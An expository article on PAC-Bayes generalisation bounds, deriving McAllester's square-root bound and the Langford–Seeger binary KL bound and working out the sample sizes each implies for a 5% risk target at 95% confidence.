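# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds and the sample sizes they imply

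## Risk, confidence and the number of examples

PAC-Bayes bounds belong to statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to past data will also work on new data. Each bound is an upper limit on a predictor's error on new examples. It combines the error on the training data with a penalty, which is larger the more the data influenced the choice of predictor. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", because the limit holds with high probability and allows a small error. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over predictors, one fixed before the data arrive and one chosen afterwards, which resemble the prior and posterior of Bayesian statistics. Because the penalty shrinks as the data set grows, one can also choose an acceptable error and solve for a number of examples that is enough to guarantee it.

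The setting is supervised learning from n examples, each an input paired with its correct answer, such as a medical scan and the correct diagnosis. The theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution and that future examples will come from the same distribution. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives an example where the second assumption fails. When a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* is applied to Twitter, its accuracy can change dramatically and the theorems no longer apply. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, identifies independence as the one assumption in the model that nobody can verify.

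A predictor h turns an input into an answer, and a loss function scores the answer from 0 (right) to 1 (as wrong as possible). In classification the loss is usually just 0 or 1, so the average loss is an error rate. The population risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new example, and the empirical risk r(h) is its average loss on the n examples at hand. We can compute r(h) but not R(h), because we don't know the distribution the examples come from. A bound also has a target risk ε, which is the population risk it should guarantee, and a failure probability δ, which is the chance that the guarantee is false. We take both to be 5%, so the confidence is 95%. This confidence refers to the random draw of the sample. The population risk of a given predictor is fixed, but the sample may be unrepresentative, just as a fair coin occasionally lands heads ten times in a row.

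### One fixed predictor

Suppose that someone chose h without looking at the n examples, and that h then gets all of them right. If its population risk were above ε, each example would have caught it out with probability greater than ε, and the chance of a clean record would be below (1−ε)^n. So it is enough to make (1−ε)^n at most δ, which happens once

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1−ε)) = 58.4.

Fifty-nine examples are enough, because 0.95^59 is 4.8% while 0.95^58 is 5.1%. Langford replaces (1−ε)^n with the slightly larger e^(−εn), which gives the simpler condition n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε and raises the answer to 60.

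The number 59 also appears in nuclear engineering. Engineers who run computer simulations with uncertain inputs use Wilks's formula, under which 59 runs are enough for the largest result to lie above the 95th percentile of all possible results, with 95% confidence. The arithmetic is the same, since the chance that 59 runs all miss the top 5% is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) caution in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* that the rule tends to overshoot the true 95th percentile substantially, and a similar caution applies to much of learning theory.

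The count of 59 also presupposes the clean record. A predictor with a population risk of 4% meets the target, yet it has only a 9% chance of getting through 59 examples without a mistake. For a predictor that does make mistakes one needs a more general tool, and the standard one is Hoeffding's inequality, which Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives as follows. For any t > 0, the average of exp(tn[R(h) − r(h)]) over all possible samples is at most exp(nt²/8), because the losses are independent and lie between 0 and 1. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c) then limits the probability that R(h) exceeds r(h) by more than s to exp(nt²/8 − nts). The choice t = 4s makes this as small as possible, namely exp(−2ns²). Setting that equal to δ gives the usual form: with probability at least 1−δ,

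R(h) ≤ r(h) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

If h makes no training errors, the square root must be at most ε, so n must be at least ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), which is 600 examples. The two-sided version, which also bounds how far r(h) can exceed the risk, replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and requires 738 examples with no training errors. If h errs on 2% of the examples, the square root can be at most three percentage points, and the one-sided bound requires 1,665 examples.

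When a predictor makes no errors on the sample, one argument needs 59 examples to certify an error rate of at most 5%, while Hoeffding's inequality, which is more convenient, needs 600. With 59 examples, Hoeffding's inequality still gives a valid limit, but that limit is 16%, because its margin is the same for a predictor that makes no errors as for one that errs half the time.

### Choosing the predictor from the data

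All of this assumes that h is fixed before the examples are seen, but learning means picking h because it does well on them. Suppose 1,000 predictors each err on 10% of new examples, independently of one another. Any one of them has about a 0.2% chance of making no errors on 59 examples, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 makes none is 86%. Someone who looks for a predictor with no errors will therefore very probably find one, and the 59-example guarantee will be false for it because its risk is twice the target.

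In a more extreme example from Seldin, the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day, and the learner may use any mapping from ID to answer. With 1,000 students and 500 random draws, the learner can always fit the sample perfectly by memorising it. At least half of the students remain unseen, and on those the mapping does no better than random guessing, so its expected risk is at least 25% while its empirical risk is 0.

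One remedy is to hold some examples back and test the finished predictor on them. This gives a test-set bound, by the same argument as for a fixed predictor. It has two drawbacks. The first is that the held-back examples are lost to training, and Langford points out that for some natural pairings of algorithm and problem, training on them too would have cut the error from 50% to zero. The second is that comparing several models on the test set and keeping the best biases the estimate of that model's error. Seldin stresses that calling some data a test set does not make the estimate unbiased.

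The other remedy is to pay for the choice. The union bound is the elementary fact that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. Suppose that the learner picks from M predictors, listed before the data arrive. The chance that any of those with risk above ε has a clean record is then at most M(1−ε)^n. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ln(1/(1−ε)),

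and the same step applied to Hoeffding's inequality gives n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²). The guarantee now covers all M predictors at once, so it no longer matters how the learner chose. The price is ln M, which grows slowly:

| Predictors to choose from (M) | ln M | Examples, clean-record argument | Examples, Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 59 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 194 | 1,981 |
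| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 328 | 3,363 |
| 2^1000 (every birthday mapping) | 693.1 | 13,572 | 139,229 |

The last row also shows why the birthday example does not contradict the union bound. With only 500 draws and 2^1000 mappings, Hoeffding's inequality limits the risk to 83%, which is higher than the 50% risk of tossing a coin. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but no better than what one knew without data.

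One can divide the failure probability δ unequally among the M predictors by fixing a prior distribution P over them and giving each predictor h the share δP(h). The bound then contains ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln M, so it is tighter for predictors that looked promising beforehand and were given a larger P(h). The prior need not express anyone's beliefs, but it must not depend on the examples, because each predictor's share of δ has to be fixed before the sample is drawn.

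The union bound can be looser than necessary. Langford notes that if all M predictors were the same one under different names, the test-set bound would apply with no correction for choosing among them. Langford also constructs learning problems for which the union bound with a prior, computed with exact binomial probabilities, is almost exactly right, so any general improvement must use further information about the problem.

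### KL divergence and the randomised predictor

A union bound needs a list, and the weights of a neural network or even of a linear classifier vary continuously. Any single setting of them has prior probability zero, so ln(1/P(h)) is infinite. PAC-Bayes theory gets round this by letting the learner return a whole distribution Q over predictors, called the posterior, and by charging for the distance between Q and P. Q may be any distribution at all, chosen after seeing the data, and it need not come from Bayes' rule. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over Q of the log ratio between the two distributions:

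KL(Q‖P) = average over h drawn from Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is never negative, it is zero only if Q and P are the same, and it is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a set of predictors that has zero probability under P. Swapping Q and P can change its value.

If P is uniform over M predictors and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the ratio is M and KL(Q‖P) = ln M, the same term that appears in the union bound. If Q spreads its weight evenly over k of the M predictors, the divergence falls to ln(M/k). For a learner with ten equally good candidates among 1,000, the divergence is 6.9 nats if it picks one and 4.6 if it spreads its weight evenly over all ten. A divergence of 500 nats corresponds to singling out one predictor from about 10^217.

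For continuous weights the usual choice is a pair of Gaussians. Let Q have mean m and covariance matrix S, and let P have mean m₀ and covariance S₀, both over d weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use the closed form

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ tr(S₀⁻¹S) − d + (m − m₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (m − m₀) + ln(det S₀ / det S) ],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and det its determinant. If every weight has the same standard deviation σ under both distributions, everything cancels except the distance between the means, and the divergence is ‖m − m₀‖²/(2σ²). Then 500 nats means that training has moved the weights, taken together, by about 32 standard deviations. Narrowing the distribution costs something too. If the means agree but Q has a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, each weight contributes 1.8 nats, so 500 nats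 would pay for pinning down only 277 weights to that precision. As Q narrows towards a single point, the logarithm grows without limit.

Because Q cannot shrink to a point here, the guarantee concerns a randomised predictor, which draws an h from Q for each new input and returns that h's answer. Its population risk R(Q) is the average of R(h) over Q, and its empirical risk r(Q) is the average of r(h). Dziugaite and Roy's version is a neural network that draws new weights at every evaluation. Alquier distinguishes this from the aggregated predictor, which averages the answers of all the predictors under Q and has its own risk. A bound on R(Q) limits only the average risk. R(Q) is 5% whether every h errs 5% of the time or half of them never err and the other half err 10% of the time. The PAC-Bayes theorem replaces the ln M in the union bound with KL(Q‖P) plus a small extra logarithm, and it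 holds for every Q at once.

### What "how many samples are needed" can mean

The question of how many examples are needed can mean at least three things. It can refer to the certified sample size, which is the n at which a given bound guarantees the target. This n is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, and it depends on the bound as much as on the problem. For the fixed predictor that makes no errors on the sample, different bounds give certified sample sizes of 59, 60 and 600.

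The required sample size can also mean the n at which the learner's population risk actually falls to ε, whether or not anyone can prove it. A predictor fixed in advance needs no examples in this sense, because its risk does not depend on the data, and the 59 examples only provide evidence of what that risk is. For predictors trained on the data, the risk can reach ε at a much smaller n than is needed to prove it. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on a two-class version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their PAC-Bayes bounds on the error were between 16% and 22%, while bounds computed from held-out examples were around 3%. By the held-out bounds, the networks met a 5% target, but the PAC-Bayes bounds were far from certifying it. Alquier notes that a certificate that the risk is at most 12%, say, also does not show whether a larger sample would bring it down or whether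 12% is the best that this set of predictors can do.

The third reading concerns every possible learner. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) ask how many examples are necessary and sufficient for a class of predictors when the guarantee must hold for every distribution that the setting allows. The answer depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. If some member of the class is perfect, every learner needs at least a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples in the worst case, as Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in 1989. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) compares this with empirical risk minimisation, which returns any predictor with the fewest training errors. For some classes that strategy can need (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples,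 which triples the leading term at ε = 5%. With noisy labels and no perfect predictor, the target becomes a risk within ε of the best in the class, and the leading term grows to d/ε². Ben-David and colleagues study the intermediate case, where the labels are free of noise but no member of the class need match them. For classes in which any two members disagree on a limited number of inputs, they show that the number of examples still grows as about 1/ε, with a factor that depends on the number of disagreements.

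For the birthday task, the union bound and the clean-record argument give a certified sample size of 13,572. If the birthdays are as random as coin flips, no learner can reach an average risk of 5% until it has seen 90% of the students, which takes about 2,300 uniform draws. If one student instead accounts for 73% of the draws and the other 999 share the rest equally, the figure rises to about 3,700. If every student was born on an even day, a learner that guesses the most common answer so far would reach the target after one example, but the union bound over all 2^1000 mappings would still give 13,572.

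## 1997 to 2003: the first theorem and its sample size

PAC-Bayes theory grew out of attempts to explain why Bayesian learning methods do well on new data. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior over predictors. The evidence is the average probability that predictors drawn from this prior assign to the observed data. David MacKay had suggested that models with higher evidence also generalise better, and *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) established the first formal link between the two. Its bound concerns the version space, the set of predictors that make no errors on the training data. According to Shawe-Taylor's summary in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, the bound on the error depends on the volume of a sphere that fits inside this set and on the number of dimensions. If the sphere is large, one can move the weights some distance in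 any direction without causing a training error.

David McAllester wanted a guarantee for Bayesian algorithms that holds even if the Bayesian assumptions are false. The prior should encode what one knows about the task, and a good prior should give a better bound, but a bad prior should never make the bound untrue. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999), first presented at a conference in 1998, set out this programme. One of its results is the union bound with unequal shares of δ, which covers only countable sets of predictors. Another theorem applies when the learner picks any set U of predictors after seeing the data and then draws a predictor at random from Q, the prior P restricted to U. Every member of U then has the same ratio Q(h)/P(h) = 1/P(U), so KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(U)). If U is the version space, P(U) is the evidence of a model without label noise, which brings the theorem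 close to what Shawe-Taylor and Williamson had studied.

McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, went from restricted priors to arbitrary posteriors. In Alquier's statement of the theorem, with probability at least 1−δ over the sample, every distribution Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8] / (2n − 1) ).

If Q puts all its weight on one predictor h, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)), and for large n the theorem is almost the same as the weighted union bound. Unlike that bound, it also covers a continuum of predictors, and it gives a better guarantee when Q spreads over many predictors with similar training errors. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, reduced the terms (5/2) ln n + 8 to ln n + 2 and gave an example of such a Q, in which a weighted mixture of the exponentially many ways of pruning an overgrown decision tree replaces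 a single pruned tree. McAllester expected a weighted vote of such predictors to do even better than a random draw from them, but left proving a better guarantee for voting as an open problem.

### The proof

Alquier gives a general version of the proof, due to Germain and colleagues (2009), in which any convex function D(r, R) can measure the gap between empirical and population risk. The choice D = 2(R − r)² leads to the square-root form.

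Take one predictor h, chosen before the data. The two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that R(h) and r(h) differ by x or more to 2exp(−2nx²). So the quantity exp(2n[R(h) − r(h)]²) can be enormous, but only on samples that are correspondingly rare, and its average over all samples stays small. McAllester estimated this average with 2n − 1 in place of 2n. The density 8nx·exp(−2nx²) has exactly the tail that Hoeffding's inequality allows, and with it the average is at most

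∫₀^∞ exp((2n−1)x²) · 8nx·exp(−2nx²) dx = ∫₀^∞ 8nx·exp(−x²) dx = 4n.

The theorem has 2n − 1 in its denominator because, with 2n in the first exponent, the two exponentials would cancel and the integral would be infinite. In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, Maurer later gave a finer argument that allows 2n in the denominator and replaces 4n with 2√n.

The next step averages over the prior. For a given sample S, let

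Z(S) = the average of exp(2n[R(h) − r(h)]²) over h drawn from P.

For each predictor h, the average over samples S is at most 2√n, so the average over both h and S is also at most 2√n. Because P is the same for every sample, the two averages can be taken in either order, so the average of Z(S) over samples is at most 2√n. This is the only step where the proof uses the fact that P does not depend on the data.

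The birthday task shows why P must be chosen before seeing the sample. Suppose that someone sees 500 draws, puts all of P's probability on the mapping that memorises them, and chooses Q = P. The KL divergence is then zero, so the bound would limit the risk to 8%, although this mapping has an expected risk of at least 25%. The average of exp(2n[R − r]²) over samples is at most 2√500, or about 45, for any single mapping chosen in advance, but at least e^62.5 for the memorised mapping, which changes with the sample.

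Q enters the proof through an inequality that holds for any function f of the predictor and any distribution Q:

average of f over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^f over P).

To prove it, write W for the average of e^f over P, and let P_f be the prior reweighted by e^f, so that P_f(h) = P(h)·e^f(h)/W. The definition of KL divergence then gives

KL(Q‖P_f) = KL(Q‖P) − (average of f over Q) + ln W,

and the inequality follows because a KL divergence is never negative. Both sides are equal when Q = P_f. This step is known as a change of measure, because it turns a statement about averages over P into one about averages over Q. It is also the reason why the KL divergence, rather than some other measure of distance, appears in the theorem. Alquier traces the inequality to an exercise in a 1959 book by Kullback for finite sets, and to Donsker and Varadhan (1976) in general. McAllester derived it differently,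 by fixing the average of e^f over P and finding the f with the largest average over Q.

With f = 2n[R(h) − r(h)]², the inequality becomes

average of 2n[R(h) − r(h)]² over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z(S).

This holds for every sample and every Q. Probability enters only through Markov's inequality, which shows that Z(S) exceeds 2√n/δ on at most a fraction δ of samples. On all the others, one can replace ln Z(S) with ln(2√n/δ). Because Z(S) does not depend on Q, the resulting bound holds on those samples for all posteriors at once. The learner can therefore compare the bounds for any number of posteriors and keep the posterior with the smallest bound, with no further correction.

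Finally, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so [R(Q) − r(Q)]² is no larger than the average of [R(h) − r(h)]² over Q. Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n) ).

McAllester's 1999 proof was less direct. It first bounded the average gap by an average of square roots, one for each predictor, and then combined them under a single root. McAllester credits Robert Schapire with the idea of working with the squared gap from the start.

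### Solving for n

The bound guarantees the target risk ε once its right-hand side is at most ε. For that, the training error r(Q) has to be below ε, and

n ≥ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2(ε − r(Q))²).

Here n appears on both sides, but it can be found by repeated substitution. A few rounds are enough, because the n on the right is inside a logarithm and has very little effect.

In the running example, the KL divergence is 500 nats, the confidence is 95% and the target risk is 5%. Suppose first that Q makes no training errors. The denominator is then 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, so every nat requires 200 examples. Ignoring the logarithm gives a first guess of n = 100,000. At that n, ln(2√n/δ) is 9.445, and the formula gives 200 × 509.445 = 101,889. Substituting this value for n raises the logarithm to 9.455 and the answer to 101,891, and further rounds don't change it. Each round shrinks the remaining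 error by a factor of about twice the KL divergence, here 1,000.

With 2% training error, the denominator falls to 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018, and each nat requires 556 examples. The successive guesses are 277,778, 283,309 and 283,315. Two extra percentage points of training error therefore multiply the certified sample size by 2.8. With 4% training error the answer would be 2.56 million, and at 5% no number of examples is enough.

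At zero training error, the 500 nats of KL divergence account for 100,000 of the 101,891 examples. The confidence requirement, ln(1/δ), adds about 600, and the term ln(2√n) adds about 1,300. A much higher confidence is therefore cheap, since reducing δ from 5% to one in a million takes only about 2,200 more examples. The logarithmic terms have changed over the years, but this has had little effect on the result. Langford (2007), in *Simple Sample Complexity for Machine Learning*, uses ln((n+1)/δ), which lies between McAllester's terms and Maurer's:

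| Version of the square-root bound | Added to KL(Q‖P) | Divided by | n, no training errors | n, 2% training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester, 1999 | ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8 | 2n − 1 | 108,000 | 301,400 |
| McAllester, 2003 | ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2 | 2n − 1 | 103,300 | 287,500 |
| Langford, 2007 | ln((n+1)/δ) | 2n | 102,900 | 286,400 |
| With Maurer's constant | ln(2√n/δ) | 2n | 101,900 | 283,300 |

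The certified sample size falls by only 6% from the first row to the last. The factor of 200 examples per nat matters much more, and it is also why Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 examples where the clean-record argument requires 59.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the KL divergence and the training error are known and do not change with n. In practice they are known only after training, and training on a sample of a different size produces a different Q, whose divergence usually grows with n. Suppose training on 20,000 examples gives a divergence of 500 nats, from which someone calculates that 101,900 examples would certify a risk of 5%. That conclusion holds only if the divergence is still 500 nats after training on 101,900 examples.

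The two numbers also depend on each other. A wide posterior that stays close to the prior has a small divergence but includes many bad predictors, while a narrow one fits the data better and lies further away. Langford's slides contain a case where one can calculate this trade-off. A linear classifier decides by the side of a plane on which an input lies. Suppose that it gets every training example right with a normalised margin of at least 0.1, which means that the angle between the input and the plane has a sine of at least 0.1. Let P be a standard Gaussian over the classifier's weight vector, and let Q be the same Gaussian shifted by a distance μ in the direction of the trained weights. Then KL(Q‖P) = μ²/2, and the training error of Q is at most the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 0.1μ. The square-root form, again for a 5% target and 95% confidence, gives:

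| Shift μ | KL(Q‖P), nats | Training error of Q, at most | Certified sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 2.3% | 141,000 |
| 25 | 312.5 | 0.6% | 84,000 |
| 30 | 450 | 0.1% | 97,000 |

The bound holds for every Q at once, so one can choose μ after seeing the data, and the best choice is about 25. Langford asks how many examples are "sufficient" to learn a classifier with this margin from 1,000 binary features. By this calculation 84,000 are enough, and the same number would be enough for a million features because the bound does not depend on the number of features.

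McAllester's 2003 paper also identifies the posterior with the smallest bound in general. For a finite set of predictors it is a Gibbs posterior, which multiplies each prior probability P(h) by exp(−β·r(h)) and rescales the results so they sum to 1. The best β is about 4n times the square-root term of the bound. If that term is five percentage points, each additional training mistake reduces a predictor's weight by 18%. The best β can be hard to find because the bound may have several local minima. McAllester therefore proposed a simpler posterior, the prior restricted to predictors whose training error lies in one narrow band, and proved that its bound is nearly as good under mild conditions.

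Even with the right values of KL and r, the result is a sufficient number of examples, not a necessary one. Suppose two people analyse the same randomised predictor, which makes no training errors. One fixed a prior 500 nats from Q and needs 101,900 examples to certify a risk of 5%. The other fixed a prior 50 nats from Q and needs 11,700. The predictor's actual risk is the same in both cases, so the sample sizes differ only because one person made a better guess at Q in advance.

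The theorem also assumes that n is fixed in advance. If a learner collects data in batches, recomputes the bound after each batch and stops as soon as it drops below 5%, the guarantee has many chances to fail. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, point out that a union bound over n makes any PAC-Bayes bound hold for all sample sizes at once. For example, sample size n can get the share δ/(n(n+1)) of the failure probability, since these shares add up to δ. In the running example this adds about 23 nats and raises the certified sample size from 101,900 to 106,500.

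### A network with a million binary weights

Alquier works through two numerical cases with a uniform prior over a finite set of M predictors. In both, the bound for the Gibbs posterior has the same form as the union bound, the smallest training error plus √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)). The easy case has 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, and the best classifier misclassifies 26% of the examples. The square-root term is 6.2 percentage points, which gives a useful bound of 32.2% on the risk with 95% confidence.

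The harder case is a small neural network that sorts greyscale images of 100 × 100 pixels into two classes. It has 10,000 inputs and one layer of 100 hidden units, and each weight is either +1 or −1. There are 10,000 × 100 weights into the hidden units and 100 out of them, which makes 1,000,100 weights and 2^1,000,100 possible networks. The logarithm of that number is 693,216 nats, or ln 2 for each weight. Suppose that some network classifies all n training images correctly. With n = 10,000, the formula limits the risk to

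√( (693,216 + 3.0) / 20,000 ) = 5.89,

which is vacuous. Alquier prints 13.58 here, but that value does not follow from the formula. It comes out if one applies the exponent 1,000,100 to 2/0.05 instead of to 2. The conclusion is the same with either number.

Alquier adds that even a million examples leave the bound vacuous. At that size the formula gives 0.59, which is below 1 but still worse than guessing at random between two classes. The bound falls below 50% at about 1.4 million examples and reaches 5% at about 139 million, because a 5% bound requires 200 examples per nat, or 139 per binary weight. Bounds for networks with ordinary real-valued weights can be just as loose. Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, tested networks with up to 4.2 million weights on MNIST and reports that conventional bounds with Gaussian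 distributions over the weights exceeded 940%.

The figure of 139 million comes from the worst case, in which only one of the 2^1,000,100 networks fits the training images. If more networks fit, Q can be spread evenly over all of them, which lowers the divergence. If one network in 10^217 fitted, or some 2^999,379 networks in total, the divergence would be 500 nats, and about 101,900 examples would be enough to certify a risk of 5%.

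Some of this spreading is possible for any network that fits. Renumbering the 100 hidden units does not change what the network computes, so each solution comes in 100! versions if no two units have the same weights. Spreading Q over these versions saves 364 nats, or about 73,000 examples, a small part of the 139 million. A pixel that is black in every training image saves more per weight. Its 100 weights have no effect on the training error, so Q can leave them as random as they are under the prior, which saves 69 nats, or about 13,900 examples, per pixel. Langford sums up this advantage over the union bound by saying that the bound counts only the bits of precision that matter to the decision.

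## 2001 to 2005: the binary KL form and the cost of the square root

In the running example with no training errors, the square-root bound requires 200 examples per nat of KL divergence, while the clean-record argument requires only about 20 per nat of ln M. The difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin is the same at every error rate. In 2001 John Langford and Matthias Seeger replaced the squared gap in McAllester's theorem with a measure that depends on the error rate, which cuts the certified sample size in the running example from 101,900 to 9,910.

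### The binary KL bound

The new measure is the binary KL divergence, which is the KL divergence between two coin flips with error probabilities q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

If a predictor errs with probability p on each example, the chance that it errs on exactly a fraction q of n examples is at most exp(−n·kl(q‖p)). Seldin shows that the chance is also at least 1/(n+1) times that limit. When q = 0, the divergence is −ln(1−p), so the upper limit becomes (1−p)^n, the clean-record formula. The same gap between q and p is stronger evidence near zero than near one half. For example, kl(2%‖5%) is 0.0121 and kl(47%‖50%) is 0.0018, so the evidence from a three-point gap is almost seven times as strong in the first case.

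The bound states that, with probability at least 1−δ over the sample, every distribution Q satisfies

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

Langford and Seeger first published a bound of this kind in a technical report. A conference paper from the same period, by Langford, Seeger and Megiddo, *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, still used McAllester's square root. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, gave a simpler proof and applied the bound to classifiers that put a Gaussian prior directly on functions instead of on weights. Seeger's version and the one in Langford's tutorial have ln((n+1)/δ) where the formula above has ln(2√n/δ). Maurer introduced the smaller term in 2004, and it is still the usual one. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025), for example, starts from this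 formula. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) lists this bound among the tightest known for losses between 0 and 1, together with Catoni's bound, which has a free parameter.

### Where 2√n comes from

The proof follows the one for the square-root bound, with n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) in place of 2n[R(h) − r(h)]². The change of measure and Markov's inequality work as before. At the end, the binary KL divergence between the averages r(Q) and R(Q) is at most the average of kl(r(h)‖R(h)) over Q, because kl is convex. The only new part is an upper bound on the average of exp(n·kl(r(h)‖R(h))) over samples, for one predictor h chosen in advance.

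Maurer replaces each loss with a coin flip that has the same mean. The proof averages a convex function of the losses, and the replacement can only raise that average, so an upper bound proved for coin flips also holds for any loss between 0 and 1. The replacement can make the bound loose. Seldin considers a loss that always equals one half. Its average is certain after one example, but the bound treats it like a fair coin.

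With coin flips, the number of errors k follows a binomial distribution, and

exp(n·kl(k/n‖R)) = (k/n)^k (1−k/n)^(n−k) / [R^k (1−R)^(n−k)].

The denominator also appears in the binomial probability of k errors, so the two cancel, and the average over samples is

Σ C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1−k/n)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to n,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n examples. The risk R has disappeared, so the average is the same for every predictor whose risk lies strictly between 0 and 1. Each term is the probability that a coin with bias k/n gives exactly k heads in n flips. No probability exceeds 1, so the sum is at most n+1, which is the constant that Seeger and Langford used.

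But only the first and last terms equal 1. For 10 examples, the terms fall from 1 to 0.39, 0.30, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.25, then rise again in the same steps. They add up to 4.66, well short of 11. For general n, Stirling's approximation to the factorial shows that every term except the first and last is close to √(n/(2πk(n−k))). The sum of 1/√(k(n−k)) over these terms is at most π, so the total is at most about √(πn/2) + 2. That is less than 2√n once n is at least 8, and Seldin's textbook covers the smaller values by direct calculation.

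Maurer also proved that the sum is at least √n, so a tighter estimate of it could save at most ln 2, or 0.7 nats. Maurer left open whether a different proof could remove the logarithm. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) keeps the exact sum in its bound, which would save 9 examples in the running example. Replacing n+1 with 2√n saves 76 out of 9,986. Maurer called this improvement "not spectacular" and measured it by the gain in confidence. At n = 10,000, a guarantee with a failure probability of 1% under an earlier form of the bound has one below 0.01% under Maurer's.

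### Solving for n and for the risk

For p above q, kl(q‖p) increases with p. The bound therefore guarantees the target risk as soon as kl(r(Q)‖ε) is at least as large as the right-hand side, which gives

n ≥ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / kl(r(Q)‖ε).

As with the square-root bound, the training error must be below ε, and solving for n takes a few rounds of substitution because n also appears inside the logarithm. In the running example with no training errors, kl(0‖5%) is 0.0513. Ignoring the logarithm gives a first guess of 9,748 examples. Including it adds 8.3 nats and raises the number to 9,910. With 2% training error, kl(2%‖5%) is 0.0121 and the bound requires 41,900 examples.

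The tightest upper bound on the risk for a given sample is the largest p at which kl(r(Q)‖p) does not exceed the right-hand side. No formula gives this p, but since kl increases with p, one can find it by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose that n is 20,000, the training error is 2% and the divergence is still 500 nats. The right-hand side is then 508.64/20,000 = 0.0254. The bound lies between 2% and 100%, so the first try is the midpoint, 51%. There kl is 0.61, which is too large, so 51% becomes the new upper end. The next midpoints, 26.5%, 14.3% and 8.1%, are also too large. The one after that, 5.1%, is too small and becomes the new lower end. Twenty halvings locate the answer to within one part in a million, and it rounds to 6.9%. The square-root bound gives 13.3% for the same sample. Seeger used Newton's method, which takes fewer rounds.

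### Pinsker's inequality

The square-root bound follows from the binary KL bound by way of Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p−q)². The derivative of kl(q‖p) with respect to p is (p−q)/(p(1−p)), so for q below p

kl(q‖p) = ∫ (x−q)/(x(1−x)) dx, from x = q to x = p.

The factor x(1−x) is the variance of a 0–1 loss with error rate x, and it is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Pinsker's inequality replaces it with 1/4 at every error rate, which gives the integral of 4(x−q), or 2(p−q)². For error rates up to 5%, the variance is at most 0.0475, less than a fifth of 1/4, and this substitution causes most of the excess in the running example.

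A sharper relaxation comes from the observation that x(1−x) is at most x, and x is at most p throughout the integral. Replacing the variance with p gives

kl(q‖p) ≥ (p−q)²/(2p), for q below p.

This bound is tighter than Pinsker's inequality whenever p is below 1/4. It still overstates the variance, because it applies the variance at the top of the range to the whole range.

| What stands in for kl(r(Q)‖ε) | Examples per nat, no training errors | n, no training errors | n, 2% training error |
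|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker, 2(ε−r)² | 200 | 101,900 | 283,300 |
| Sharper relaxation, (ε−r)²/(2ε) | 40 | 20,300 | 56,600 |
| Exact kl(r‖ε) | 19.5 | 9,910 | 41,900 |

All three rows use the same predictor, prior, data and confidence. About nine tenths of the 101,900 examples in the first row, and more than four fifths of the 283,300, are needed only because of a simplification in the algebra.

### When the square root is expensive

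With no training errors and a target of ε, the denominator of the sample size is −ln(1−ε) for the exact bound, which is slightly more than ε, and 2ε² for the square-root bound. The square-root bound therefore requires about 1/(2ε) times as many examples. Halving the target roughly doubles the sample size for the exact bound and quadruples it for the square-root bound. For a divergence of 500 nats and a target of 20%, the exact bound requires 2,270 examples and the square-root bound 6,350. At 1% they require 50,700 and 2.56 million, and at 0.1% they require 510,000 and 257 million.

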